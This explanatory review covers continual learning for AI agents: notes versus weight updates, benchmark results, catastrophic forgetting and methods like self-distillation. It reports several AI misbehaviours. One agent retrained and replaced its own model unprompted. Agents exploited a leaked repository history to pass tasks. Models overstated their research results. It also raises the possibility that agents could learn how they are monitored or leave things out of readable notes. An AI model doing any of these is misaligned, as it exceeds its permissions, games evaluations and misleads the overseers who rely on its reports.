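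Subramani and colleagues would like future agents to resemble Claude Code, with memories in plain language that people can edit, and visible reasoning whenever the agent uses them. They also want to put into text some of what developers now train into weights. In one method they describe, by Biddulph and Carroll, a second model looks at an agent's attempts and their scores, then proposes better instructions, which people can read to see what the agent has learned. Biddulph and Carroll concede that this doesn't perform as well as reinforcement learning on the weights. Subramani and colleagues suggest using it for the updates that matter most for safety and training the weights for the rest. They also think an early lead for text could last, because developers would build tools around readable notes and then find it hard to switch.

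Companies could still loosen these limits to get better performance. Subramani and colleagues consider it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will offer the public agents with unbounded, unreadable updates, especially if notes are enough for most office work. But they expect other developers to release open versions, and if those were much more capable, the companies might follow. Companies might also use such agents internally for very hard problems, such as cancer research, where Byrnes's argument for changing the weights is most relevant. Agents that run on open models may even change their own weights before anyone decides to allow it. In controlled experiments by the security company Irregular, described in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered it without being told to.

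### Dangerous knowledge left out of training

Some developers try to make a model safer by removing dangerous material, such as instructions for making biological weapons, from its pretraining data. A frozen model can still read such material in its context window, but Subramani and colleagues think it can absorb and combine only a limited amount that way. An agent that learns well after release could acquire the missing knowledge.

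A developer could filter what the agent learns from, but an attacker could spread harmful material over many innocent-looking conversations. Services that let customers fine-tune a model have an easier task, because they can examine the whole training set at once. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that filtering pretraining data is the strongest current defence against fine-tuning for harmful purposes. Subramani and colleagues cite this finding but doubt that the defence would work for agents that learn continually. The same doubt applies to filtering out information about safety measures, because an agent could learn after release how its developer monitors it.

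The better an agent is at learning, the less protection filtering gives. If Byrnes is right that a model can't master an unfamiliar science from a textbook in its context window, filtering protects a frozen model quite well, and the protection would weaken mainly when the weights start to change. Storing memory as text also helps, because a filter can check what the agent saved as well as what it saw. Filtering might still influence a model's character early in training, even if the model later learned the facts that were filtered out.

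### How continual learning could make agents safer

Learning after release would also let developers correct mistakes sooner. If the billing agent misunderstood the refund rule in a situation nobody had foreseen, its developer could train it on that case within days. Subramani and colleagues think this might work better than adding another line to the agent's instructions, which is the usual fix now. They are unsure whether a method that teaches skills well would teach good conduct equally well.

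Readable memory would give people more to inspect. An agent's notes might reveal a plan that took shape over several weeks, which a monitor that sees only the agent's actions and current reasoning might miss. One commenter suggested that what an agent chooses to remember is probably better evidence of its values than what it says, because memories are harder to fake. That may be true of agents that write notes only for their own use, but an agent that knew people were reading its notes could leave things out.

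Memory could also improve an agent's reports about itself. Some researchers train models to confess when they have broken a rule. But at least at OpenAI, the system removes a model's reasoning from the context once it has answered, so when the model confesses, it may lack the information to explain what it did. An agent with a detailed record of its past could give a fuller account, provided it was honest.

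Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about character training, which aims to give a model a stable personality and values. If the training is robust enough, neither a badly chosen reward nor a long period of reflection would change the model much. For agents whose weights change in use, they suggest adding a little character training before each new release, perhaps daily, in a cycle like Cursor's. This would return part of the last-mover advantage to safety work. The approach depends on character training that holds up much better under fine-tuning than today's does, which they list as a research goal.

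Chan connects the problem with the older one of forgetting. Losing safety training while learning a new job is a form of forgetting, so a method that prevents forgetting might also preserve alignment. The philosopher W. V. Quine described a person's beliefs as a web, in which experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge but hardly moves those near the centre, such as the rules of logic. Chan uses this image to ask whether developers could build networks with a similarly stable core, and notes some evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a shallow layer on top of what a network already does. Developers would also have to get the right values into the core and decide how flexible those values should be.

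## Do agents with fixed weights improve with experience?

Fixing an agent's weights at release would do little harm if the agent could learn what it needs through notes and its context window. Watching one agent work makes it hard to tell whether it is learning, because its tasks change over time. If a billing agent repairs more faults in November than in September, it may have learned something, or November's faults may have been easier. A fair test gives the same model the same tasks twice, once with all the notes and context it has accumulated and once without them.

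### Measuring what experience adds

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a test of this kind from 301 problems in six domains:

- fixing 19 bugs in two open-source Python projects
- mapping the transmitters in a radio band over 90 scans, with many of them silent at any given time
- estimating survival rates for a fictional disease from five studies that name and code their variables differently
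- answering 40 questions about an unfamiliar database
- playing 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits
- forecasting a furniture company's sales for 12 years running, with data from only one of its three stores each year

The problems in each domain share a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training. For example, one poker opponent calls every bet, so an agent that notices this can bet more on its good hands. Asawa and colleagues designed the sequences from scratch because a strong model can do well on a series of ordinary benchmark tasks without learning anything from them.

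They score each system by its gain. Let $\bar r_{\text{exp}}$ be a system's average reward when it keeps its experience, $\bar r_{\text{fresh}}$ the same system's average when it starts each problem from nothing, and $r_{\max}$ the highest average possible:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{exp}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

The numerator subtracts what the system could already do. The denominator is the room it had left to improve, so a system that goes from 0.8 to 0.9 gets the same 50% gain as one that goes from 0.2 to 0.6. A negative gain means experience made the system worse.

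### The database that changes halfway

The database task resembles the billing job. The database holds Amazon product data and reviews in ten tables, with abbreviated column names whose meaning is not obvious. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for office products and musical instruments. An agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question. A correct answer after $q$ queries scores $1 - q/15$, and a wrong one scores zero.

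In question 8, the agent must count the verified purchases in the electronics data. An agent that remembers which table holds the electronics reviews, and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, needs one query and earns 0.93. An agent starting fresh needs two or three queries because it has to find the right table and column first.

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column remains, so a query that uses it still runs and returns an outdated number. Some dates disappear from the old date column for musical instruments, and one table is renamed and loses some rows. The agent has to notice that some of what it learned is now false and keep the rest.

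Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best here. It averaged 0.205 per question from fresh starts and 0.551 with experience, so its gain was

$$\frac{0.551 - 0.205}{1 - 0.205} \approx 44\%$$

No agent could get a perfect score when it first starts working with an unknown database, because that would require answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries. The gain therefore understates how close a system came to the best possible learner.

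### What the systems gained

Across all six domains, the highest gain was 25.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved it with the simplest method, which keeps the whole conversation in the context window. The other systems had more machinery. One gave the model a notepad to update at every turn. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step, and ACE maintains a playbook that it revises after every problem. Two models ran with several of these methods:

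| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole conversation | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole conversation | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
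| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Some of these differences are within the margin of error. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, which has slightly different totals, lists Sonnet at 24.1% with both plain conversation and Claude Code. But the dedicated memory systems mostly did worse than plain conversation, and ACE, the most expensive system, was among the weakest.

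Keeping notes could make an agent perform worse. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand fresh, and 115 when it kept a notepad. On the bug fixes, the domain closest to the billing agent's work, four of the twelve systems did worse with experience than without it. Claude Code's gain there was too small to distinguish from zero.

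Asawa and colleagues found that models often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Some instead overreacted to feedback. In the sales task, an agent decided from one year's score that it had overestimated demand for a bed in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. When the next score was slightly lower, it forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Another agent had useful evidence from earlier medical studies but gave 28 of 36 patient groups identical survival estimates because the current study didn't measure the variables that defined those groups.

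These results fit Amodei's confidence in the context window better than HunterJay's plan to use notes. But the sequences were short enough for a plain conversation to work, and three months of billing work would not fit in one. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any method that changes the weights, such as test-time training, so the benchmark can't show whether such a method would have done better. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, but in late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems.

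### Later models

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on different tasks in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents with fixed weights, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, short series of machine learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. Each agent worked through a series once in a continuing session and once starting fresh on every problem.

Experience made all five agents faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the best solutions from the continuing sessions scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than those from sessions without experience, but by the deadline the lead was only 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with experience, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 finished slightly lower. The strongest models could apparently work out in half an hour most of what they would have learned from experience.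 Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the small differences mean little.

In a further experiment on energy forecasting, agents started each problem in a fresh session and received written lessons from earlier problems in the series, lessons from an unrelated series, or none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated lessons improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones. Some of the benefit of notes may therefore come from general advice on how to work, which a developer could supply before release. *AgentCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, addresses the related problem of whether an agent can build up reusable experience without interference from irrelevant experience. According to Qin and colleagues, it uses controlled streams of tasks in coding, deep research and language reasoning.

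Notes look more useful when later tasks depend on things the agent could only have learned earlier. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models over 346 rounds of work and found that every memory setup beat having no memory. Adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one helped less reliably, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. In *Learning on the Job*, whose authors work at The Memory Company, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large both improved by storing rules drawn from feedback. Each also did better with the other's rules than with none, which is more encouraging for a company switching models than the MemCollab result.

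A larger benchmark, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), has 120 professional tasks of five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the levels, even with feedback and a second attempt. This result shows that the tasks are difficult, but it is little evidence about learning because the agents never repeated the tasks with their memory reset. *Continual Learning Exam* says that such a comparison would be needed to measure how much retained knowledge contributes.

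### Ordinary work without a reset

Most real jobs are not designed to reward learning. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks and scoring of two existing benchmarks but removed the fresh start between tasks. In one, agents fixed up to 40 issues in the same code repository in a single session. In the other, they acted as assistants on a simulated phone.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as they did from fresh starts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower on average. All three produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens. On the repository issues, they opened fewer files and began editing sooner, as an engineer who knew the code would. But they also became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average score on those issues barely changed, but the share it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

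The phone tasks show how a saved shortcut can become a systematic error. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more than 130 contacts. Across the three models, runs whose scripts had fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, versus 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. This is only a correlation, but the billing agent could easily make the same mistake with a script that reads invoices.

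Agents can quickly learn to exploit a fault in their test setup. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a faulty setup left the repository's later history visible. The agents discovered that this history contained the correct fixes, and by the third task they were solving everything. When they started fresh on each task, they never exploited the fault, because each reset erased what they had found.

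Increasing the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million did not help. With the larger window, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below its fresh-start result on the repository issues, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points below its own, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 15.1 points below. This is evidence against the idea that longer windows alone will let agents remember more.

### One task for twelve hours

The evidence is more favourable when an agent stays on a single problem. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 134 tasks in fields from software to theorem proving, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. People needed an average of 57 hours per task. Agents can test their own work and submit versions to a hidden judge for feedback.

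An agent that makes enough attempts can raise its best score through luck alone. To separate luck from learning, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or as six independent two-hour attempts. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. So experience helped, but some of the 6.9-point difference must come from the agent not having to redo half-finished work in the continuous run.

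A longer context window did help here. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one. This result probably differs from Froger and colleagues' because everything in the window concerned a single problem, whereas working through 40 separate issues leaves a lot of text that is no longer relevant.

Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far, $S$, closely follows a simple curve in the time $t$:

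$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the level at which progress would stop, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is when the agent is halfway to that level, and $\beta$ sets how abrupt the progress is. The researchers suggest that each solved part of a task helps the agent solve the rest, so progress is slow both when little has been solved and when little is left. Progress on individual tasks is much more irregular. On a task that involved reconstructing a gravitational wave signal, only 27 of an agent's 224 submissions noticeably improved its score.

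Opus 4.8's gains levelled off early. Its average score rose from 39.0 points after two hours to 51.3 after 12, but the last two hours added only 0.4. An agent can evidently learn a lot within hours, but that doesn't mean it would still be learning months later.

Newer models improve much faster. On 18 tasks where all the models began with similar scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). The researchers estimate that the two-hour gain doubles about every three months. This supports HunterJay's expectation that each new model will learn better from text, although a more capable model would also improve faster simply by having better ideas.

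### Text and weights on the same tasks

Few experiments directly compare storing what a model learns in text with storing it in weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model run without reasoning. Two methods rewrite the model's instructions, four retrain all its weights, and two make smaller changes, such as adding a component that stores compressed text.

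In the first experiment, the model had to learn tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt, improved results on the financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. The best method, SDFT, retrained the weights while keeping the model close to its own earlier answers, and ended with all three scores at or above where they started.

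The second experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia from month to month. GEPA learned the new facts best, but its accuracy on unchanged facts fell. SDFT, which had been very good at accumulating skills, did badly here and lost about half its accuracy on the unchanged facts. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, was the best compromise. A third experiment involved predicting share prices from company reports, and the reward was mostly noise. GRPO did poorly, SDFT did well, and GEPA got worse at predicting future years.

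So the best place to store a lesson depended on the kind of change. This is the strongest evidence for changing weights, but it comes from a small model, and the paper warns that larger or reasoning models may behave differently. GEPA also had to fit every lesson into one prompt, whereas the billing agent could keep its notes on tax rates and databases in separate files and revise one without changing the other.

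In a final experiment, agents carried out chains of actions in a web version of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. A written playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Retraining the small model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success from zero to 40%. Both methods helped at every chain length, but success with either was close to zero by ten steps.

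### Training models to use their experience

Like HunterJay's loop and MAGE, a method from Froger and colleagues trains a model before release to make better use of its experience. They tested it on Muse Glimmer-30B, an assistant model much smaller than the leading ones. This model had performed much worse without resets, solving 45.8% of the repository issues from fresh starts and 25.6% in a continuing session.

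Their method, Seq-RL, begins each training example with about 100,000 tokens of an earlier session, including its failures. The model then attempts six more tasks without a reset. Its reward for task $i$ depends on that task's score $r_i$ and on the average score of the tasks that follow:

$$R_i = \beta r_i + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{6-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{6} r_j$$

with $\beta = 0.85$, and only its own score counts for the last task. The model therefore earns a little more for leaving its session in a state that helps later on. Training used only phone-assistant tasks, but success on the repository issues in a continuing session rose to 42.0%. Ordinary training on the same tasks, one at a time, left it at 24.4%. The Seq-RL model also ran more tests on its code.

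Most of the improvement came from training with the long history at the start. A model trained with that history but on single tasks reached 41.3%, though it wrote much longer outputs. The Seq-RL model's 42.0% with a long history is still below the 48.0% it scored from fresh starts, so training reduced the harm from a long history but did not make the history help it solve more issues. The model did gain on a separate benchmark whose sessions build on each other, where its success on physics problems rose from 35% to 55%.

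This partly supports the critic who told Byrnes that reinforcement learning could teach a model to learn from its context. The weights changed during training and could stay fixed afterwards. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that continual learning doesn't strictly require weight updates, but it accepts that current agents can't reliably improve over long deployments.

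### Building new knowledge

None of these experiments tested Byrnes's prediction that a model with fixed weights can't develop a set of new concepts and then work fluently with them. The nearest evidence is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which OpenAI published in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

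A month later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

It is unclear whether any weights changed during these runs, which matters a great deal for Byrnes's argument. If the weights were fixed, the 10,000 agents could build on one another's discoveries only through text. If they all ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of work in total, the same length of time as in Byrnes's thought experiment about a sealed data center, but in parallel. It would then be hard to maintain that models with fixed weights soon get stuck without human help. If OpenAI instead trained the agents on their own partial results as they went, the proof would not be evidence against the need for changing weights.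 But if the proof contains useful new concepts, it would count against Byrnes's further belief that language models can't invent such concepts and train them into themselves.

That last condition is the main uncertainty. A proof can settle a famous question by combining known ideas in a new way, which is how Byrnes already explains success on long programming tasks. The origin of the main idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Mathematicians could help settle the matter by checking whether the proof introduces new concepts that its later steps depend on.

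Epoch AI (2026) got a very different result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. These were released models, so their own weights presumably stayed fixed while they worked.

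Byrnes would have expected this failure, but differences in feedback could also explain it. A mathematician's agent can have each step of a proof checked immediately, while a machine learning experiment is slow and its result may be noise. Epoch AI also tried two newer models that already knew of the human method. They did better, as expected if knowledge in the weights is what matters, but still didn't fully solve the task. Something besides missing concepts was holding them back, perhaps the same weakness in following up early results that Qin and colleagues saw in their agents.

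Neither result is evidence for or against Byrnes's prediction about the textbook. The mathematics was in a field the models had already been trained on, and Epoch AI's test did not include a textbook. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would be a much more direct test.

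## Can weights be updated during use without damaging earlier abilities?

Suppose the billing agent does have to learn some things by changing its weights. Continuing to train the model on its work as it goes along usually damages its earlier abilities. A network with a single weight $w$ shows why. Task A needs the network to output 2 and task B needs it to output 4, so the losses are $(w-2)^2$ and $(w-4)^2$. After training on A, $w$ is 2. If each step of training on B then halves the remaining distance to 4, $w$ moves to 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and the loss on A rises from 0 to 1, 2.25 and 3.06. No value of $w$ suits both tasks, and training on B moves $w$ past the best compromise, which is 3.

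Large networks have billions of weights, so there is usually some setting that handles both tasks, but training may not find it. Suppose we add a second weight $v$ that only task B uses, so that the output is $w$ on A and $w+v$ on B. The setting $(w, v) = (2, 2)$ would be perfect for both tasks, giving 2 on A and 4 on B. But if training on B starts from $(2, 0)$, it changes both weights equally, because they affect the error on B equally, and it stops at $(3, 1)$. The output on B is now correct, but the output on A has moved from 2 to 3, because B's loss doesn't include the error on A.

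This is catastrophic forgetting on a very small scale. A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the example, training on both tasks together would arrive at $(2, 2)$. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, accept that replay works but call it inefficient, because the number of examples to replay grows with the model's experience. The billing company doesn't have the developer's training data to replay.

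### Losing the ability to learn

Besides forgetting earlier abilities, a network can become worse at learning anything new after long training on changing material. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that a network can become worse at learning new tasks as training continues. The researchers trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then kept training it on new pairs, thousands in all. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score on new pairs meant that the network was learning less well. It classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

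The same thing happened to a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. The ant walked well until the friction of the ground changed, then did worse after each further change. Even with constant friction, its walking improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. Most of the units in its network had stopped responding to anything, and its weights had grown steadily larger.

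Two remedies worked well. One penalizes large weights. The other, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at every step. Dohare and colleagues didn't try either on large language models, because a systematic study would have needed many training runs costing millions of dollars each.

### A day's work as training data

A day of billing work also provides very little training data, as HunterJay pointed out, and all of it covers one subject. Lin and colleagues warn that repeated updates on such data are especially likely to damage a model's general abilities.

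Updating a model's weights on new text may not teach it much. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model with about seven billion weights on short passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the text again. Training on a passage raised the model's accuracy from 32.7% to 33.5%. Learning to predict the passage's exact wording evidently did little to help the model answer questions worded differently.

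The agent's experience also lacks a grade for each action. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one run of a coding agent can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and a single bad command among hundreds hardly affects the final score. If the billing agent makes 300 changes in a week and a customer complains on Friday, the complaint is evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't identify which change training should discourage.

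### Staying close to the original model

Some kinds of training damage a model much less than others, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that would predict the damage. The one that worked was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

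It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree on every output $y$, and grows as they differ more. Here the two are the model's probabilities before and after training, measured on the new task.

They tested this first on a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network could answer by naming any digit of the right kind, so many different answers were equally correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone, sometimes with fixed answers to copy and sometimes with reinforcement learning that rewarded any correct answer, and its skill with clothing declined. The loss of skill followed the same curve when plotted against the divergence, whatever the training method. The curve explained 96% of the variation in this small network and 71% in language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted the loss much less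 consistently.

Reinforcement learning damaged earlier abilities less than training the model to copy example answers. It makes the good answers among those the model already gives more likely. If a billing model can write a valid refund record in three formats, reinforcement learning will mostly leave it with the format it already favors, while training it on a clerk's records will make it switch to the clerk's format. Copying caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers worked out which correct answers were closest to what the network already tended to produce and trained it on those, so the advantage isn't unique to reinforcement learning.

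A developer can use this measurement without a list of everything the model could do before. But it is an average, so a rare ability could disappear without changing it much.

### Self-distillation, step by step

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and the billing company may have only examples of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn from examples while staying close to the original model. It relies on the fact that a model usually performs better with a worked example in its context window:

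1. The company provides a prompt $x$, such as a disputed invoice, and a demonstration $c$, such as an experienced clerk's reply.
2. The model, acting as the student, sees only the invoice and writes its own answer $y$.
3. The same model, acting as the teacher, sees the invoice and the clerk's reply. It doesn't write an answer, but computes how probable it would have made each token of the student's.
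4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity that training tries to make small is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the student and $\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)$ the teacher.

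Suppose the invoice comes from the old module that stores whole euros. At the point where the answer names the unit, the student gives "cents" a probability of 0.9 and "euros" 0.1. The teacher, having read the clerk's reply, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence at this token is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.95} \approx 2.4$$

which is large, so training will change the weights to fix it. At a token where the student gives 0.98 and 0.02 and the teacher 0.97 and 0.03, the divergence is about 0.002. Training therefore concentrates on the places where the demonstration made a difference and leaves the rest of the model's style of answering mostly alone. Copying the clerk's reply would have pulled on every word.

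Shenfeld and colleagues ran a slightly different version of the formula. They swapped the two sets of probabilities in the divergence because that worked better in practice, and they used a slow-moving average of the student's weights for the teacher.

The method depends on having a good teacher, which is the model itself when given a demonstration. In a test that required the right call to a software tool, the model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them with a demonstration. To check that the teacher was not just copying, the researchers read 50 of its chains of reasoning and found them all sound. The teacher was also close to the original model, with a divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy the demonstrations.

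They then trained one model on three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, it learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones. With copying, each skill declined once training moved on to the next. In another experiment the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its original training, from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles:

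| Method | All details correct | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Copying answers to questions about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Unchanged model with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might be "Which countries needed international aid in 2025?", when no article answers it in those words. Self-distillation did very well on such questions, which suggests that the model had absorbed the facts properly. But the method in the last row did slightly better without any training. For facts, the experiment therefore gives a company little reason to change the weights if its agent can find the right document. The indirect questions are also far simpler than Byrnes's linear algebra test.

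Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as copying and took about four times as long. It did worse than copying on a model with three billion weights, because such a small model learns too little from an example in its context. It did four percentage points better than copying at seven billion weights and seven points better at 14 billion, so larger models may benefit more. The student model also developed odd behaviors, such as opening with "Based on the text" when there was no text, and still lost some earlier abilities. In the comparison of eight methods on small models, self-distillation was poor at retaining facts that stayed the same while others changed repeatedly. A theoretical analysis, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), finds little difference between self-distillation and copying on a single task, and a tradeoff between accuracy on that task and retention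 of earlier ones.

For the billing agent, the larger obstacle is the supply of demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues had expert answers, and they leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. Self-distillation also doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, because it only makes permanent what the model can already do with the right text in its context. If a model can't learn a new science from a textbook in its context, the teacher can't either, and has nothing to pass on.

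Cursor has used a similar method to train a commercial model, Composer 2.5. When the model tried to call a tool that didn't exist, the training program inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point, then trained the model to match the probabilities it produced with the reminder present. The correction applies only to the bad command, even if it is one among hundreds. A person or program still has to find the mistake and write the hint.

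### Letting the context carry the details

Another way to protect the weights is to give them less to learn. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning forces everything into the weights, including details of one task that would fit in a prompt. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, adjusts both the weights and a small set of $K$ prompts to raise the average reward:

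$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_k)\big]$$

Here $y_k$ is the model's answer to problem $x$ when it uses the $k$th prompt, $r$ is the reward for that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems and answers. Each training cycle starts with GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method from the comparison on small models, which tries prompts on the upcoming problems. A second model with fixed weights reads the attempts and error messages and proposes better wording. GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model's weights for six steps while that model uses those prompts.

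Tiwari and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B, using tasks that a program could grade: predicting the output of code, solving mathematics problems, and checking claims against several documents. Fast-Slow Training matched the best score of ordinary reinforcement learning in a third of the training steps on code prediction and claim checking, and in about 70% of the steps on mathematics, then reached higher scores. At equal reward, the model it trained diverged up to 70% less from the original.

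The speed comes from learning from failed attempts, as shown by an artificial puzzle in which the model must find a path between two points in a network. The untrained model almost never succeeded, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to reinforce and made no progress for about 250 steps. With text feedback that identified where a path went wrong, the model started earning rewards at around step 50.

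The researchers also tested plasticity, the ability to keep learning new tasks. They trained a model on mathematics with either Fast-Slow Training or ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained it on claim-checking with ordinary reinforcement learning. After Fast-Slow Training, the model learned claim-checking nearly as well as a model without the mathematics training. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its claim-checking score fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. So a language model may lose plasticity after training on only one other task. The evidence is limited, because the same test after physics training gave a much smaller gap, 24.2% against 19.9%.

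In one continuous 600-step run, the researchers trained on claims, then code, then physics, for 200 steps each. During the code stage, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score from 18.5% to 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8%.

The split of learning between text and weights depended on the task. On claim-checking, the new weights with the old prompt scored 11.6%, the new prompts with the old weights scored 10.6%, and the two together scored 21.2%. On mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the weights. On related tasks outside the training set, the model did about as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, despite its smaller divergence.

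Stephanie Chan has suggested another reason context might protect weights. A model that can tell from its context which task it is doing could confine its updates to the weights that matter for that task. Chan presented experiments on this hypothesis in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*.

### Changing only a few slots

In the example with two weights, training could have changed only $v$ and solved task B without damaging A. Lin and colleagues did something similar in a real language model. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding a set of trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up only the few slots that match it best.

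Some slots hold general knowledge, such as grammar, and changing those would do wide damage. The training program therefore gives each slot $i$ a score:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ counts how often the new material uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that all of them use scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A slot that accounts for 0.4% of the lookups on the new material and that only nine of the batches use scores about 0.018. The program trains the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main experiment) and freezes everything else.

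Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% when they trained an adapter. With the sparse method, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other two methods.

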